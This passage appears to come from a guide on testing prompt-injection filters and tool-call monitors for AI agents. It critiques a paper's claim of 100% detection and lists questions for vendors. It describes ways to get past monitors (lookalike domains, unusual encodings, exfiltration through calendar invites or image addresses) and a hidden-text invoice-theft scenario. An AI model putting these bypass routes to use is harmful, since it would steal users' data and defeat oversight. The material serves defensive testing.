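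### How to test a filter

The same procedure works for classifiers, judge models, hardened prompts and the model's own resistance. Before testing, the company should fix the filter's threshold and write down what counts as a successful attack, what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed. It should test the whole application, because text that passes the filter does no harm if the assistant ignores it.

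For the accounts assistant, testers can fill a copy of the database with invented customers and set up a mailbox for the attacker. An attack succeeds if an invented record arrives in that mailbox, or if the assistant reports a false bank account to the clerk. The company should report the success rates for these two outcomes separately, because a defence may prevent one and not the other. When Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling models to trust the main task over later contradictory text, the overall attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. The paragraph stopped every attack that forged reviewers' scores but had no effect on the theft of session secrets.

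Known attacks are a useful first check, since a filter that fails against them needs no further testing. Adaptive attacks come next, using both automated search and human testers, and both should receive a description of the filter and feedback after each attempt. Because search results vary from run to run, testers should repeat the search several times and use more than one attacking model. In the 21-scenario benchmark, three attacking models together found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they made three times as many attempts.

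Testers should attack each scenario repeatedly and report the share of scenarios broken after one, ten and 100 attempts. People should read the attacks that were scored as successful, because an automated attacker can exploit the scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without exposing a real weakness in the defence.

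The company should test separately for false alarms on its own traffic, including unusual but legitimate messages. If a filter raises no false alarms in n randomly chosen legitimate messages, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would therefore need about 3,000 such messages without a false alarm. It should also count how many tasks the filter interrupts.

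### How to test a monitor

A monitor's code should hold whatever the model proposes, so most of its test doesn't need a language model.

1. **Review the policy.** People who know the business list calls that should pass and calls that should fail, before they read the rules. They then compare the list with the monitor's decisions and work out the most harmful call that each rule permits. For a rule that allows one email to a supplier, that might be an email containing another supplier's prices.
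2. **Vary the arguments.** Testers rewrite every forbidden call in as many ways as they can, with lookalike domains, extra recipients, unusual encodings and indirect file paths. They check what the tool actually does, because it may interpret an argument differently from the monitor.
3. **Look for bypass paths.** They list every way that data or money can leave, including calendar invitations, image addresses, tools on the provider's servers and background jobs. They then try each one from inside the application and watch for the effect at the other end. The monitor's log is not enough, since it contains only the calls that the monitor received.
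4. **Assume a fully compromised model.** A script takes the model's place and proposes whatever it likes, including long sequences of individually permitted calls, repeated approval requests and calls made while the monitor is restarting or overloaded.
5. **Run legitimate work.** With the real model back in place, the company measures how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes, how long they take and how often it has to ask a person.

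Even one forbidden effect in the first four steps is a fault to repair. If one in 10,000 spellings of an address gets past the monitor, the measured attack success rate is 0.01%, but an attacker who finds that spelling can use it every time.

For designs that track labels, testers should also try to corrupt the values that the agent passes between tools. To test human approval, the company can mix harmful requests with ordinary ones, as Anthropic did, and place some of the harmful ones late in a long session.

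### A published claim of 100% detection

*Protecting Context and Prompts: Deterministic Security for Non-Deterministic AI* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) reports "100% detection with zero false positives". Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, which has a platform for securing AI agents, and Rao works at the online-safety organisation ROOST. The paper is a good case for practising the distinction between a guarantee and a measured result, because it contains a real guarantee as well as a measured result.

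In their system, each instruction that an agent derives from a user's request carries a cryptographic signature, a record of the instruction it came from and the original request. It also carries a policy with a list of allowed resources A, a list of denied resources D and some constraints, such as read-only access. When the agent derives a new instruction, the software combines the policies of the parent instruction, the tool and the organisation:

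A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

A resource must therefore be on all three policies' allowed lists, and any one policy can deny it. A checkpoint verifies the signature and policy before each tool call. The system also protects the agent's history with a hash chain. The short digest of each step depends on all the steps before it, which makes later changes to the history detectable.

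The paper has four theorems about the policies:

| Theorem | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic restriction | A derived instruction never has more permissions than its parent | The parent may have too many |
| Transitive denial | A resource denied at one step stays denied at every later step | The same data may exist under a name that the rule does not match |
| Bounded derivation | A chain of instructions cannot exceed a set length | A theft may take only two steps |
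| No privilege escalation | No later instruction can reach a resource that the user's original policy denies | Nobody may have thought to deny it |

With these properties, a compromised agent cannot grant itself or another agent extra permissions by wording an instruction cleverly, provided that every call goes through the checkpoint and the signing keys and agent registry are secure. Progent provides a similar guarantee, using a solver to prevent permissions from growing without approval.

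But the theorems would not prevent the invoice theft if the clerk's original policy allowed the assistant to read email, query the database and send email. The hidden text leads the model to derive two new instructions, and the software signs both with the agent's key, as it would any other instruction. The signatures are valid, the permissions have not grown and the chain of instructions is short. The hash chain records the invoice, including the hidden white text. A company rule against outside recipients would stop the theft, but the same rule would also stop it in an ordinary monitor.

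Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their system does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. They call policy writing its biggest limitation ("garbage in, garbage out"). For attacks that stay within the policy, they add a language model that scores how far an instruction has drifted from the user's request. This layer is probabilistic, even if it always gives the same score to the same text, and the paper's table describes it as advisory.

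The tests cover 24 attack variants in six categories: injection, disguised text, gradual changes of meaning, tampering with the agent's history, chains of tool calls, and replayed instructions. The researchers chose these variants themselves, and the paper describes no attacker who adapted to the defence. Even if the 24 were a random sample of real attacks, catching all of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%. Stopping the five variants that change the meaning gradually depends largely on the language model's judgement. For one of these, the listed defence is a vote among three models, which the paper elsewhere mentions as future work.

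The paper calls its six categories exhaustive, but none covers a summary with a false bank account or an image address that the clerk's browser loads. It reports zero false positives without giving the number of legitimate requests tested, and it does not name the language model. It puts the added running overhead at 1.8%, in line with an earlier report on the same platform.

A buyer should ask who will write the policies, and should test them with a script in place of the model. The buyer also needs to know whether the semantic check can block a call or only raises a warning, how often an adaptive attacker gets past it, and how many of the company's own tasks the agent still completes. The buyer should also ask where the agent's signing key is kept, because an attacker who obtains it can sign instructions without using the model.

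### Questions for any vendor

- **What exactly can never happen?** A guarantee names an event, such as an email to an address outside an approved list. "Stops prompt injection" does not, and David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim it.
- **Does the claim still hold if the attacker writes everything the model outputs?** If not, it depends on the model's behaviour and is a measured rate.
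- **What must be true for the guarantee to hold?** The answer should cover the policy, the routes around the layer, the trusted data and the keys, and say who checks each of them.
- **Who attacked it, what did they know and how many attempts did they have?** A rate from a fixed list, or from one attempt per scenario, does not predict the success of an attacker who keeps trying.
- **How many cases are behind each percentage?** This applies especially to 0% and 100%.
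- **What would one successful attack mean?** It disproves a guarantee, or reveals a broken assumption. A measured rate already allows for some.
- **How much legitimate work still gets done?** The answer should come from the same settings as the security results.
- **Which attacks remain when everything works as specified?** A vendor who cannot name any has probably not looked for them.
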